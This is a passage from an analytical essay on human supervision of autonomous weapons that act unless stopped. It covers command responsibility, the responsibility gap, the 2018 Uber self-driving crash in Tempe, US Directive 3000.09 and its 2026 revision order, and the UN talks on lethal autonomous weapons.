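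Because a commander is liable only if he has effective control, a faster weapon could reduce his liability. He clearly has some control over a weapon that gives him 10 minutes to intervene, but may have none over one that acts in half a second. Buchan and Tsagourias reply that his duty begins before he deploys the weapon, when he must understand its limits and have its defects corrected, and that it continues afterwards. If a cyber weapon inside a closed enemy network is about to commit a crime and nobody can reach it, they suggest that the commander may have to warn the enemy.

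### Miller's version

In *Command Responsibility*, Miller, a US Army lawyer, notes that commanders control an operation as a whole, through planning, training and limits on where and when their forces may fire, and have never controlled each pull of the trigger. He would require designers to give commanders the same kind of control over autonomous weapons. A commander would have to understand what the weapon can do, be able to limit at least its area and hours of operation, and be able to find out why it did something unexpected.

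His example is a weapon that hunts tanks and is slightly worse than a person at telling them from civilian vehicles. The commander could confine it to roads far from towns, at hours with little traffic, and put up roadblocks to keep civilians out. Closer to a town, she would also need to mark areas where it may not fire. If that still left too much risk, she would need a person to supervise the weapon, and would have to decide beforehand whether it should stop attacking if jamming cut the link between them.

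When something goes wrong, the commander must report it, and someone with enough expertise must investigate. If she ignored the weapon's known limits, she may be criminally liable. If her superiors gave her misleading information about its reliability, they may be held responsible instead.

Critics see a loophole, because nobody is liable if a commander follows every rule and the machine still does something nobody could have foreseen. Miller accepts this but says it can happen only once, because the same failure is foreseeable the next time. He compares it to a satellite-guided bomb that goes astray because of an unexpected fault. The first accident may be lawful, but a commander who keeps dropping the bombs without an investigation breaks the law.

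This rule is sensible for a single fault that one weapon reveals, but every new fault has its own first time, and a software update can introduce several. If 50 weapons run the same program, a fault could cause 50 wrong attacks the first time it appears. The comparison with a bomb is also imperfect, because a person chose the target that the bomb missed, whereas an autonomous weapon may have chosen the wrong target itself. Miller admits that his scheme depends on investigators being able to explain what the machine did. If they can't, he thinks commanders will have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

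### Is there anyone left to blame?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that some machines leave a responsibility gap. A machine's manufacturer or operator is normally held responsible because they can predict and control what it does. If the machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, neither may be able to foresee its behaviour, so blaming them would be unfair, and the machine can't be held responsible either.

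Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, applied this to weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the buyers that it could choose the wrong targets, and neither they nor the officer who sent it controls what it chooses. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for deaths like these, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

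Command by negation adds a supervisor who can stop an attack, but this doesn't settle who is responsible if she had only half a second to act or her display lacked useful information. In those cases, investigators can blame her for an attack she had no real chance to stop.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a complicated automated system, the nearest operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Her cases include Three Mile Island and Air France Flight 447. Devitt applies the idea to sane, well-meaning soldiers whose part in an automated decision is so small that they no longer understand or control it, and she does not hold them responsible.

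If nobody at the controls deserves the blame, it may lie with people who acted earlier. Someone chose the weapon, the tests it had to pass, its firing criteria and the number of machines one person should watch. These people usually had weeks or months to think, so they can't plead lack of time as the supervisor can. In the Tornado shootdown, for example, someone had chosen Patriot's broad firing criteria long before the crew saw a symbol on the screen.

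*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) distinguishes direct control, such as an operator's power to override a machine, from indirect control, which rests on the trust people can place in the machine's performance. If an organisation relies on design and testing to keep a machine safe, the people who design and test it should answer for more of the result. In exceptional cases, Buchan and Tsagourias would even treat outside programmers who largely determine how a weapon behaves as commanders.

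This makes the gap much narrower for weapons such as Patriot and Phalanx, which follow rules that people wrote. It also narrows the gap for machines that learn. Even if nobody can predict a particular mistake, the person who deploys an unpredictable machine near civilians knows it is unpredictable and has chosen to take that risk.

Spreading responsibility over many people can also leave nobody to convict. If twenty engineers, testers, buyers and officers each made a small and fairly reasonable mistake, a criminal court may find none of them guilty enough. Organisations can still be made to pay. After Knight Capital's failure, the SEC penalised the firm, not the technician who missed one server. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed that states should similarly pay for serious harm done by their autonomous weapons. Compensation would help victims, but it would not punish an individual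 who deserved it.

### Instructions signed in advance

To make the earlier decisions easier to trace, Devitt proposes that a commander sign an "advance control directive" before deploying a machine that may act too fast for people or out of their reach. She bases it on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves.

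The commander would first work with lawyers, engineers and other experts to run the machine through simulations. They would slow down fast actions, such as a response to a cyberattack, so that people could think through each decision, and speed up long ones, such as an underwater patrol, so that people did not lose concentration. The directive would then describe the machine, the conditions it can work in, the missions it may carry out, the legal rules that apply, and the commander's aims and tolerance for risk. It would also state who is responsible for each function, and include safety procedures, plans for recovering a damaged machine, and the records the machine must keep.

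The main attraction of a signed directive for command by negation is that signing is an act. Suppose a captain signs one authorising her ship to fire by itself until 6 a.m. at anything that approaches from the north below 50 metres and faster than 250 metres per second. If the ship then hits a low-flying friendly jet, she can't say that she only failed to intervene. Captains who set the firing rules for Aegis already do something similar, but a directive would also show what they knew about the risks and who had advised them.

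Devitt acknowledges that the medical model has a poor record. Patients' conditions change quickly and in ways they did not foresee when they wrote their directives, and researchers have found little connection between directives and the outcomes that matter. She answers that people can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that it will not depart from what was agreed. The first point is good, but the second is less reassuring, because a veto is meant to guard against a machine that sticks to its instructions after circumstances have changed.

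A directive could also produce a new crumple zone if a junior officer has to sign a long document the manufacturer wrote. Devitt's conditions address this. She says that a commander who received only part of the relevant information can't be fully responsible, and that senior commanders should understand the directive and accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment. Her proposal has not been put into practice, and she notes that Australia, her example of how it might work, has not committed to it.

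### The Tempe crash

A fatal crash in Arizona shows how investigators and prosecutors have divided responsibility in practice. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. The car, a modified Volvo, drove itself, and her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. This was command by negation, because the car would keep driving itself unless she intervened with the brake or steering wheel.

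The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. It includes a log of what the car's software did.

| Seconds before impact | The car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg about 107 metres ahead and classed her as a vehicle | Had just looked down |
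| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classed her as a bicycle outside its path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classed her as an unknown object partly in its lane, and planned to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised that it was about to hit her, and held back from braking for one second | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
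| 0.02 | Gave up control when she took the wheel | Began to steer away |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people who cross outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber trained its drivers to expect such people, and drivers told investigators that they encountered them routinely.

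Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the delay, the software could check the danger or the driver could take over, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard just to soften the impact.

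Vasquez had working controls and a duty to watch the road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond in time to prevent the crash. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. Nobody could have responded usefully to an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact, but Vasquez's job was to watch the road without waiting for one. By the time she looked up, most of the time she had to respond had passed.

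She had spent nearly 11 minutes, or 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, looking down towards the centre console. Once, on the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Streaming records show that a television programme was playing on her account throughout the trip. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, her lawyers said that the programme was playing on a phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at a messaging app for Uber employees on a work phone.

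The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and too little protection against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. Several decisions had removed a possible safeguard:

- Uber switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while its software was driving, because the two systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, and its system avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three.
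- About five months before the crash, Uber reduced the crew from two people to one. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two.
- Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. They had caught 18 drivers breaking the company's phone policy in less than a year, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings.
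- Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

The NTSB also criticised Arizona's weak oversight of testing and found that Herzberg had drugs in her blood that may have impaired her judgement. The agency does not decide legal liability.

Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The local county attorney had a conflict of interest, so Sheila Polk, the attorney for a neighbouring county, took the case. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but did not explain why. She wrote the letter in March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report. By then, Uber had settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme, according to Meyer (2019).

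In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, so no jury weighed her conduct against Uber's. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. LAist reports that the prosecutor told the court she had "one job and one job only", while her lawyer said that with only one employee in the car, a crash was a matter of time.

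Vasquez only partly fits Elish's description. She had working controls and enough time, and she spent much of the trip looking away from the road, so she was blamed for her own failure as well as the system's. But the NTSB noted that people are very poor at watching automation for failures, and Uber's safety case relied on one person doing that at night, on a route she had already completed 73 times. Uber lost money and reputation, but the only criminal conviction was that of Vasquez, who had the least say in how the system worked.

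### What the records have to show

Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash because the car had recorded its classifications, planned movements and alarms, and a camera had filmed Vasquez's face. Data from the tablet she used to report problems contradicted her statement that she had been using it just before the crash.

Even good records can mislead. Herzberg appears in the video from the car's forward camera only about two seconds before the impact, which suggests that no driver could have stopped. Polk doubted that the video showed what a person would have seen, and asked for expert analysis. When police recreated the scene under the same lighting, an officer driving at 5 miles per hour could see a person with a bicycle from 194 metres away, almost ten seconds at the speed of the crash. The low speed and knowing what to look for made the person easier to spot, but the test still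 shows that a camera's recording can differ from what a human would see.

For a weapon, investigators need to know what the sensors detected, what the supervisor's screen displayed and when, and whether a stop would have worked at each moment. Suppose a ship's log shows that the display labelled a contact as a missile at 5 seconds, the ship launched at 16 seconds, and an abort would have worked until 30 seconds. The supervisor had 11 seconds to veto the launch and another 14 to abort the attack. Suppose the ship also received a friendly identification signal at 9 seconds. If the display showed it, she has to explain why she did nothing; otherwise, investigators should question whoever designed and accepted the display.

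The log should also show whether the link was working, how many other decisions were waiting for her, and whether she had opened the details of this one. These records would help distinguish a supervisor who agreed with the machine from one who never looked. A weapon that explodes destroys any records it carries, so it would have to transmit them beforehand or leave a copy at the control station.

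A log of the last 30 seconds would still direct attention to the supervisor. To judge everyone else, investigators need the test results, the settings and the name of the person who approved them, earlier reports of similar errors, and the reasons for giving her so many machines to watch. At Tempe, an independent agency obtained the history of Uber's staffing decision as well as the video of its driver. When the US Navy investigated the Vincennes, it had to judge its own crew, combat system and training programme.

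## What do military rules require of weapons that a human can only stop?

The US armed forces may use weapons that fire unless someone stops them. The main American policy on these weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets no minimum for how long a person must have to stop them. It binds only the US military. Britain and NATO have published more general principles, the EU's AI Act excludes military systems, and the countries discussing a treaty on autonomous weapons have not yet agreed on one.

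### A supervised weapon is still an autonomous weapon

The directive classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only what an operator has selected, either a single target or a specific group, such as one formation of enemy tanks. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human help once it is switched on. A weapon that searches an area for any tank of a given model is autonomous, because naming a model does not count as selecting a specific group.

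The directive treats operator-supervised weapons as one kind of autonomous weapon, so a Patriot battery in automatic mode is autonomous even when its crew is watching closely and can stop it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), which explains the policy to members of Congress, obscures this by equating autonomous weapons with humans out of the loop and contrasting them with supervised ones. It also quotes an older definition that refers to a "human operator". The directive's current text has only "operator", which changes little because the directive defines an operator as a person.

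A weapon counts as operator-supervised only if it is designed so that operators can intervene and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The standard is the amount of damage, however many seconds the operator has to intervene. A gun that allows three seconds might qualify because it can do little harm in that time, while a swarm that allows thirty might not. But the directive sets no numerical limit on acceptable damage. Officials would have to decide, for example, whether a weapon still qualifies if it could hit six wrong targets before its supervisor could stop it, as the faulty drone did in the earlier example. For harm to civilians, the directive refers officials to the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent, which engineers can't easily turn into a specification for a stop button.

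The definition also concerns ending engagements, which an operator can do with either an abort or a veto. An operator who learns of an attack only after it has begun may therefore have enough control to meet the definition, provided she can limit the damage.

The definition requires that operators be able to end an engagement even when the weapon system has failed, and the directive counts jamming, spoofing and poor communications among the causes of failure. Read strictly, this rules out a drone whose only stop is a radio command that an enemy could jam. Such a drone would need another safeguard, such as permission that expires unless the operator renews it. But the directive does not set a figure for how often the stop must work, so a manufacturer could argue that a jam-resistant radio is enough.

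### Which weapons skip the senior review

Most new autonomous weapons need two approvals, one before formal development and one before the armed forces can use them. Three senior officials must give each approval, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy take part in both. Among other things, the officials check that the weapon allows for human judgement and that its method of selecting targets accounts for the risk to everything else nearby.

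Operator-supervised weapons can skip this review if the armed forces intend to use them only for certain kinds of defence:

| What the weapon defends | Conditions for skipping the review |
|---|---|
| An installation with people in it | It attacks materiel, as local defence against attacks that leave little time or involve many weapons at once. It may be somewhere else and connected by a network. |
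| A crewed ship, aircraft or vehicle | The same. It may be aboard or connected by a network. |
| A deployed uncrewed vehicle or vessel | It attacks materiel. The attack need not be urgent or large. |

The first two rows describe the cases in which command by negation did best in the loss model, because failing to fire could kill the people the weapon was defending. That justification is weaker for the third row, because losing an uncrewed boat kills nobody aboard, which makes the harm of holding fire, *M*, smaller and waiting for approval more attractive. Yet the directive sets fewer conditions for defending the boat than for defending a warship with 300 sailors.

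The US military's dictionary defines "materiel" to include ships, tanks and aircraft, which usually have people inside. The restriction excludes weapons meant to target individual soldiers, but an uncrewed boat that fired at a crewed speedboat would still be attacking materiel. The restriction also doesn't protect against mistaken identity, as happened in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

A weapon that skips the senior review must still undergo testing and legal review and meet the requirement for human judgement. A commander would need the senior officials' approval to send a ship's defensive system out to hunt enemy boats, because the exemption does not cover that use. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review when the military need is urgent. A recent law requires the Pentagon to inform Congress of any such waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

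### When a weapon has to stop by itself

The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagement within the time and area that its commander and operators intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. This safeguard does not depend on a supervisor noticing anything.

Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to search a square 5 km across for 20 minutes. During that time, it may attack unless someone stops it. After that, it must stop or request approval to continue, and if jamming blocks the reply, it can't continue. The directive therefore permits command by negation only within the set area and time, beyond which the weapon needs active approval.

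The protection this gives depends on how tightly the commander sets the limits. The directive would also permit a ten-hour search over an area 100 km across, if the commander intended it and the rest of the policy allowed it. The limits also don't protect an ambulance that drives through the square in the twelfth minute.

### What the directive leaves out

The directive sets no minimum veto window and no limit on how many machines one operator may supervise, so giving one operator half a second to stop each of 40 drones would break no numerical rule. It also doesn't require anyone to measure what share of a weapon's errors its operators catch in time.

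The main obstacle to weapons that a human can only stop is the general requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government said in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term whose meaning can vary between weapons and between functions of the same weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, this judgement covers how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control. A captain who carefully chose the firing rules could therefore have exercised appropriate judgement even if nobody had time to veto a particular shot.

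There is a reasonable case for not setting a fixed minimum number of seconds. A five-second minimum would have stopped Phalanx from firing at the faster missile in the earlier example, when its crew had just over three seconds. A three-second minimum would have allowed it to fire, but would be far too short for someone deciding whether a building is a school. The directive could still have required each weapon's developers to measure its veto window and state how many weapons one person can supervise in that time. Senior reviewers can ask for these figures, because they have to verify that the controls and training allow human judgement. But the defensive weapons that give operators the least time are mostly exempt from senior review.

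Other provisions help the supervisor indirectly. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, distinguish what the operator has to do from what the system will do, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive also adopts the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. That principle is the closest the directive comes to a general duty to provide a way to stop the weapon. It is hard to reconcile with the directive's definition of autonomous weapons, which includes weapons that operators can't override, and the directive does not explain how to do so.

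Once a weapon is in use, the military branch that owns it must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing. The Pentagon's director of testing can also order the collection of data on its performance. The directive does not require that data to include counts of vetoes, late vetoes or errors that operators let through, though these would best show whether supervision works.

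### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

In a memorandum dated 5 June 2026, President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. One of its stated aims was to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

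Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected a week later in a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) argued that weaker safeguards and hurried reviews could lead American weapons to kill American or allied troops, or civilians in countries that host US bases. Those countries might then restrict the bases or close their airspace. An adversary would therefore have a reason to trick a hastily tested weapon into causing such an incident. He asked what would prevent such deception, whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory, and who would deal with harm to civilians.

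Enemies can trick a weapon with false sensor data, but Gallego had not seen the revision he was writing about, so his letter is not evidence that the Pentagon has removed any safeguard. Tan (2026) took a middle position in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, arguing that the definitions needed an update because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

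The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by 5 December 2026, three months after the deadline. It could still have revised the directive privately. The law requires the defence secretary to notify Congress's defence committees of any change within 30 days, but the public may not see that change. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the best available guide to American policy, though it may be incomplete.

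In April the Pentagon approved new doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets, without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the doctrine and described it in June, in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine states that a human in the loop currently initiates actions, and it describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which fairly describes command by negation. It adds that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems, and warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. The passage is in a chapter on the future of targeting, so it shows what planners expect and does not authorise any particular weapon.

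Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Phalanx and Patriot can both select and strike targets on their own in their automatic modes. The official's statement can be accurate only if "AI" excludes older software that follows fixed rules, or if the official did not consider those decisions critical. Either way, the statement is a poor guide to what the directive allows.

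The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would create a separate command for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own budget, career fields and authority to carry out operational tests. On 30 September, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to prepare a route to a similar command by 1 October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Senate proposal would not itself give a supervisor more time to stop a weapon, but it might affect supervision through testing. A command that exists to field autonomous weapons quickly would also judge whether they were ready, and might be less inclined to spend months finding out how many errors its operators miss. The provision was only in the Senate's version of the bill, so it may not become law.

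### Britain and NATO

In a policy published in 2022, Britain's Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person could supervise the weapon as it operates or set its limits beforehand, but would not have to choose each target. The ministry gave the example of an attack on a ship by hypersonic missiles, in which the ship's defences might have to open fire faster than a person could react. It therefore accepted that even a veto may be impractical in some defensive emergencies.

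NATO's 2021 principles for military AI call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The wording closely follows the Pentagon's 2020 principle, and neither sets a time limit.

Türkiye, another NATO member, has been more explicit. At UN talks in Geneva on 4 September 2026, its delegate responded to a draft that referred to human control and judgement. According to a machine-made transcript published by the UN, the delegate said these words should not be read as requiring constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, and that the draft should not rule out autonomous functions, including self-protection, within limits a person had authorised in advance. That would leave room for command by negation and for weapons that nobody can stop once launched.

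At a preparatory meeting the following week, Britain's delegate welcomed the experts' report and asked for any further work to have broad support, but did not discuss who should choose targets, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of reporting by the Guardian, lists Britain, France, Germany and Türkiye among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement in November. It also reports that European and NATO countries had supported a new protocol or said they were willing to consider one, so the alliance had no single position. A government can oppose a binding treaty and still require human approval in its own forces, so its votes at the UN are weak evidence of what its operators are allowed to do.

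### What the UN draft requires

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs. Its 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026 an expert group under a Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, tried to agree on what an instrument on autonomous weapons might contain.

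Under GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December 2025, countries should ensure that these weapons can be "deactivated in a timely manner" and/or can destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Because of the "and/or", a weapon can satisfy this clause even if no human can stop it. A loitering munition that nobody can call back would qualify if it destroyed itself after two hours without finding a target. If it dived at the wrong radar in the first hour, its operators could not carry out their duty under Article 57 to call off an attack that is plainly a mistake.

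The draft doesn't define "timely" either. Deactivating a weapon may also do less than ending an engagement, since switching off a launcher doesn't stop the missiles it has already fired. The draft's limits are more useful to a supervisor who wants to prevent the next wrong attack. The draft calls on countries to restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a weapon can carry out by itself, and to make sure the weapon can't significantly change its own mission without human intervention.

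| | US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | UN draft (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Must a person choose each target? | No | No |
| Must a person be able to stop the weapon? | Yes, if it is to count as operator-supervised | No, if it can stop or destroy itself |
| How quickly? | Before damage becomes unacceptable | "In a timely manner" |
| Limits on time and area | Those the commander intends, after which the weapon must stop or ask | Countries should set them, and also limit the number of engagements |
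| Limit on machines per supervisor | None | None |
| Legal force | Binds the US military, with waivers | None |

The clause on stopping a weapon was still in the draft in the final week. Human Rights Watch's statement of 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), urged countries to keep the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon, which the draft listed as part of human control and judgement. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wanted a future treaty to go further and ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. The American directive contains no such ban, although such a weapon would have to pass the senior review.

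The group adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September, after late changes. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. The United States had sought flexibility over how people exercise judgement, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The final version still affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, but it no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. A supervisor who can't predict a weapon or understand its choices will find it harder to recognise a mistake in time, so these cuts affect how useful a veto is even if the clause on deactivation survived. Human Rights Watch does not list that clause among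 the cuts, which suggests but does not prove that it survived.

The group also changed its description of an autonomous weapon. The December draft covered systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. In September the chairman explained that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers' purpose or its main function. On that reading, Patriot counts even when its crew has chosen semi-automatic mode, because it could fire by itself in the other mode. Like the American directive, he also distinguished between a particular formation that people have picked out and a general class of targets. The group's description prevents a government from exempting a weapon merely by adding a stop button.

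### The November review conference

The convention's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' report. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the United States instead proposed five years of discussion about optional guidelines. Russia had already told the preparatory meeting that it saw no need for new restrictions and that each country should decide how humans control these weapons.

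Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text shrank over the last night. At about two in the morning on 21 November, delegates were considering a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to both parts. By half past three, the prohibitions and restrictions had gone, and "negotiate" had become "elaborate". Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and he blames both governments. But diplomats quoted in the Guardian said that Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith, while the American delegates had looked for a compromise.

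Under the agreement, the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty remained possible. The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not ordered immediate negotiations, and noted that 163 countries had called for them in a UN General Assembly committee in October. That committee needs only a majority, whereas Russia or the United States alone can block a treaty under the convention.

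Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside the convention, as happened with the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Russia and the United States have not joined that ban. If they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, two of the main developers could set their own terms for supervision. If the talks stay within the convention, the experts will have to decide by 2028 whether every autonomous weapon needs a way for a person to stop it, or whether a timer that ends its mission is enough.

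## Is the power to stop a weapon enough human control?

Even if every autonomous weapon had a working stop button, people would still disagree about whether a human controlled it. Diplomats and campaigners usually argue about this in terms of "meaningful human control", a phrase that Bode and Watts trace to Article 36, a British campaign group, in 2013. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that people must keep some control over the use of force, but they disagree about how much is enough and whether someone has to exercise it at the moment of the attack.

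### When there is no time for anything else

A veto is easiest to defend on a warship under missile attack, where the crew may have only seconds to respond. People who think a veto is enough here only need to show that the machine will make few errors and that waiting for approval would kill more people. Their argument doesn't depend on the supervisor catching many errors.

David Omand, a former director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, extends this reasoning in Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code*, adapted from a talk in June 2026. He argues that hypersonic missiles, jamming and drone swarms are forcing people to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they supervise machines whose rules they set beforehand. He thinks no policy can prevent this change. A person would still take responsibility for the system and its limits, which he describes as "meaningful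 human authority, although not individual human decision".

In 2014 Omand chaired a commission that thought nobody could program autonomous weapons to obey the Geneva Conventions in ground fighting. Advances in AI have changed his mind. He now thinks commanders could give a machine numerical weights for military gain, civilian harm and the other things a soldier has to consider. The machine would record how it applied them, and the commander who set the weights would answer for the result. Investigators could examine that record more easily than a decision made in three seconds under fire.

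But the decision depends on the machine's estimates as well as the commander's weights. Suppose a commander values destroying a rocket launcher at 10 and counts each expected civilian death as −3. The machine estimates two deaths, calculates 10 − 6 = 4, and fires. If five civilians were beside the launcher, the correct value was 10 − 15 = −5, and the machine shouldn't have fired. Anyone reading the log would find that the machine used the commander's weights correctly and that the mistake was in its estimate, which the commander didn't make. Many legal experts also doubt that numbers can replace a person's judgement of whether civilian harm is excessive, according to *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint project of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

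The best reply to the missile-defence argument accepts that it holds for missile defence but objects to extending it further. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* points out that automated air defences work within a narrow range of conditions that people set in advance. Those conditions can widen without anyone deciding that they should, as they did when Patriot inherited Safeguard's firing logic, and a stop button does not prevent this.

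### A veto in name only

Critics of the veto as a standard argue that someone can have the power to stop a weapon without being able to use it sensibly. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) starts from the premise that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control. Its second premise is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding what is happening, does not really control the weapon. The same reasoning applies to a supervisor who leaves a stop button alone because the display looks normal.

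Roff and Moyes list four elements of control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human action, with the potential to intervene; and accountability, including for failing to act. Bode and Watts are more specific about the operator. She must understand how the system chooses targets, where it tends to go wrong, and the situation around her, and she must be able to question the machine's choice and abort the attack. Bode and Watts argue that air-defence crews often can't do these things, and that decades of handing tasks to machines have gradually lowered what armed forces accept as control, although no government announced a lower standard.

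The table tests two invented weapons against these requirements. Both act unless a supervisor stops them.

| Requirement | Ship's missile defence, 11 seconds to veto | Drone hunting army trucks in a town, 30 seconds to veto |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable, reliable and transparent technology | Mostly met, because it follows fixed rules and meets few kinds of contact | Doubtful, because a town is full of things nobody tested it on |
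| Accurate information | Met if the display also shows airliners and friendly aircraft | Met only with live video and some knowledge of who is nearby |
| Ability to question the machine's choice | Slight, since she can compare the label with one other source at most | Fair for one truck, poor if several drones announce attacks together |
| Time and means to step in | Enough for an obvious mistake | The same, unless jamming cuts the link |
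| Someone who answers for the result | The captain who set the firing rules | The supervisor for mistakes she could see, otherwise the commander who sent the drone |

The drone gives its supervisor almost three times as long as the ship does, but the ship comes closer to meeting the requirements because the sea is simpler than a town. The stop button helps meet only the requirement in the fourth row. Roff and Moyes accept intervention there by another system or process instead of a human. "Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, so an automatic cut-off might satisfy them where no person could react. Bode and Watts would not accept an automatic cut-off as a substitute for a capable operator.

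The ICRC has reached a similar view based on the laws of war. According to Boulanin and colleagues, it seriously doubts that armed forces can use autonomous weapons lawfully in most circumstances, particularly when conditions change quickly or the weapons operate over large areas and long periods.

Strict requirements could make ships harder to defend, though. A Phalanx crew can't question a target in three seconds, so a law requiring that they be able to would force the navy to switch off the gun's automatic mode, even with a missile on the way. Supporters of missile defence can reply that the crew has little control over the shot but does control when the gun is in automatic mode and where it may fire. This argument is more honest than claiming that the button gives the crew control, and it shifts the debate to what people decide before the gun fires.

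### Control before the weapon is switched on

Some people think the most important act of control is choosing where and when a weapon may fire, and they see the veto as a backup. A commander who sets these limits in advance can consult maps and lawyers, and the limits apply to every attack even when nobody is paying attention.

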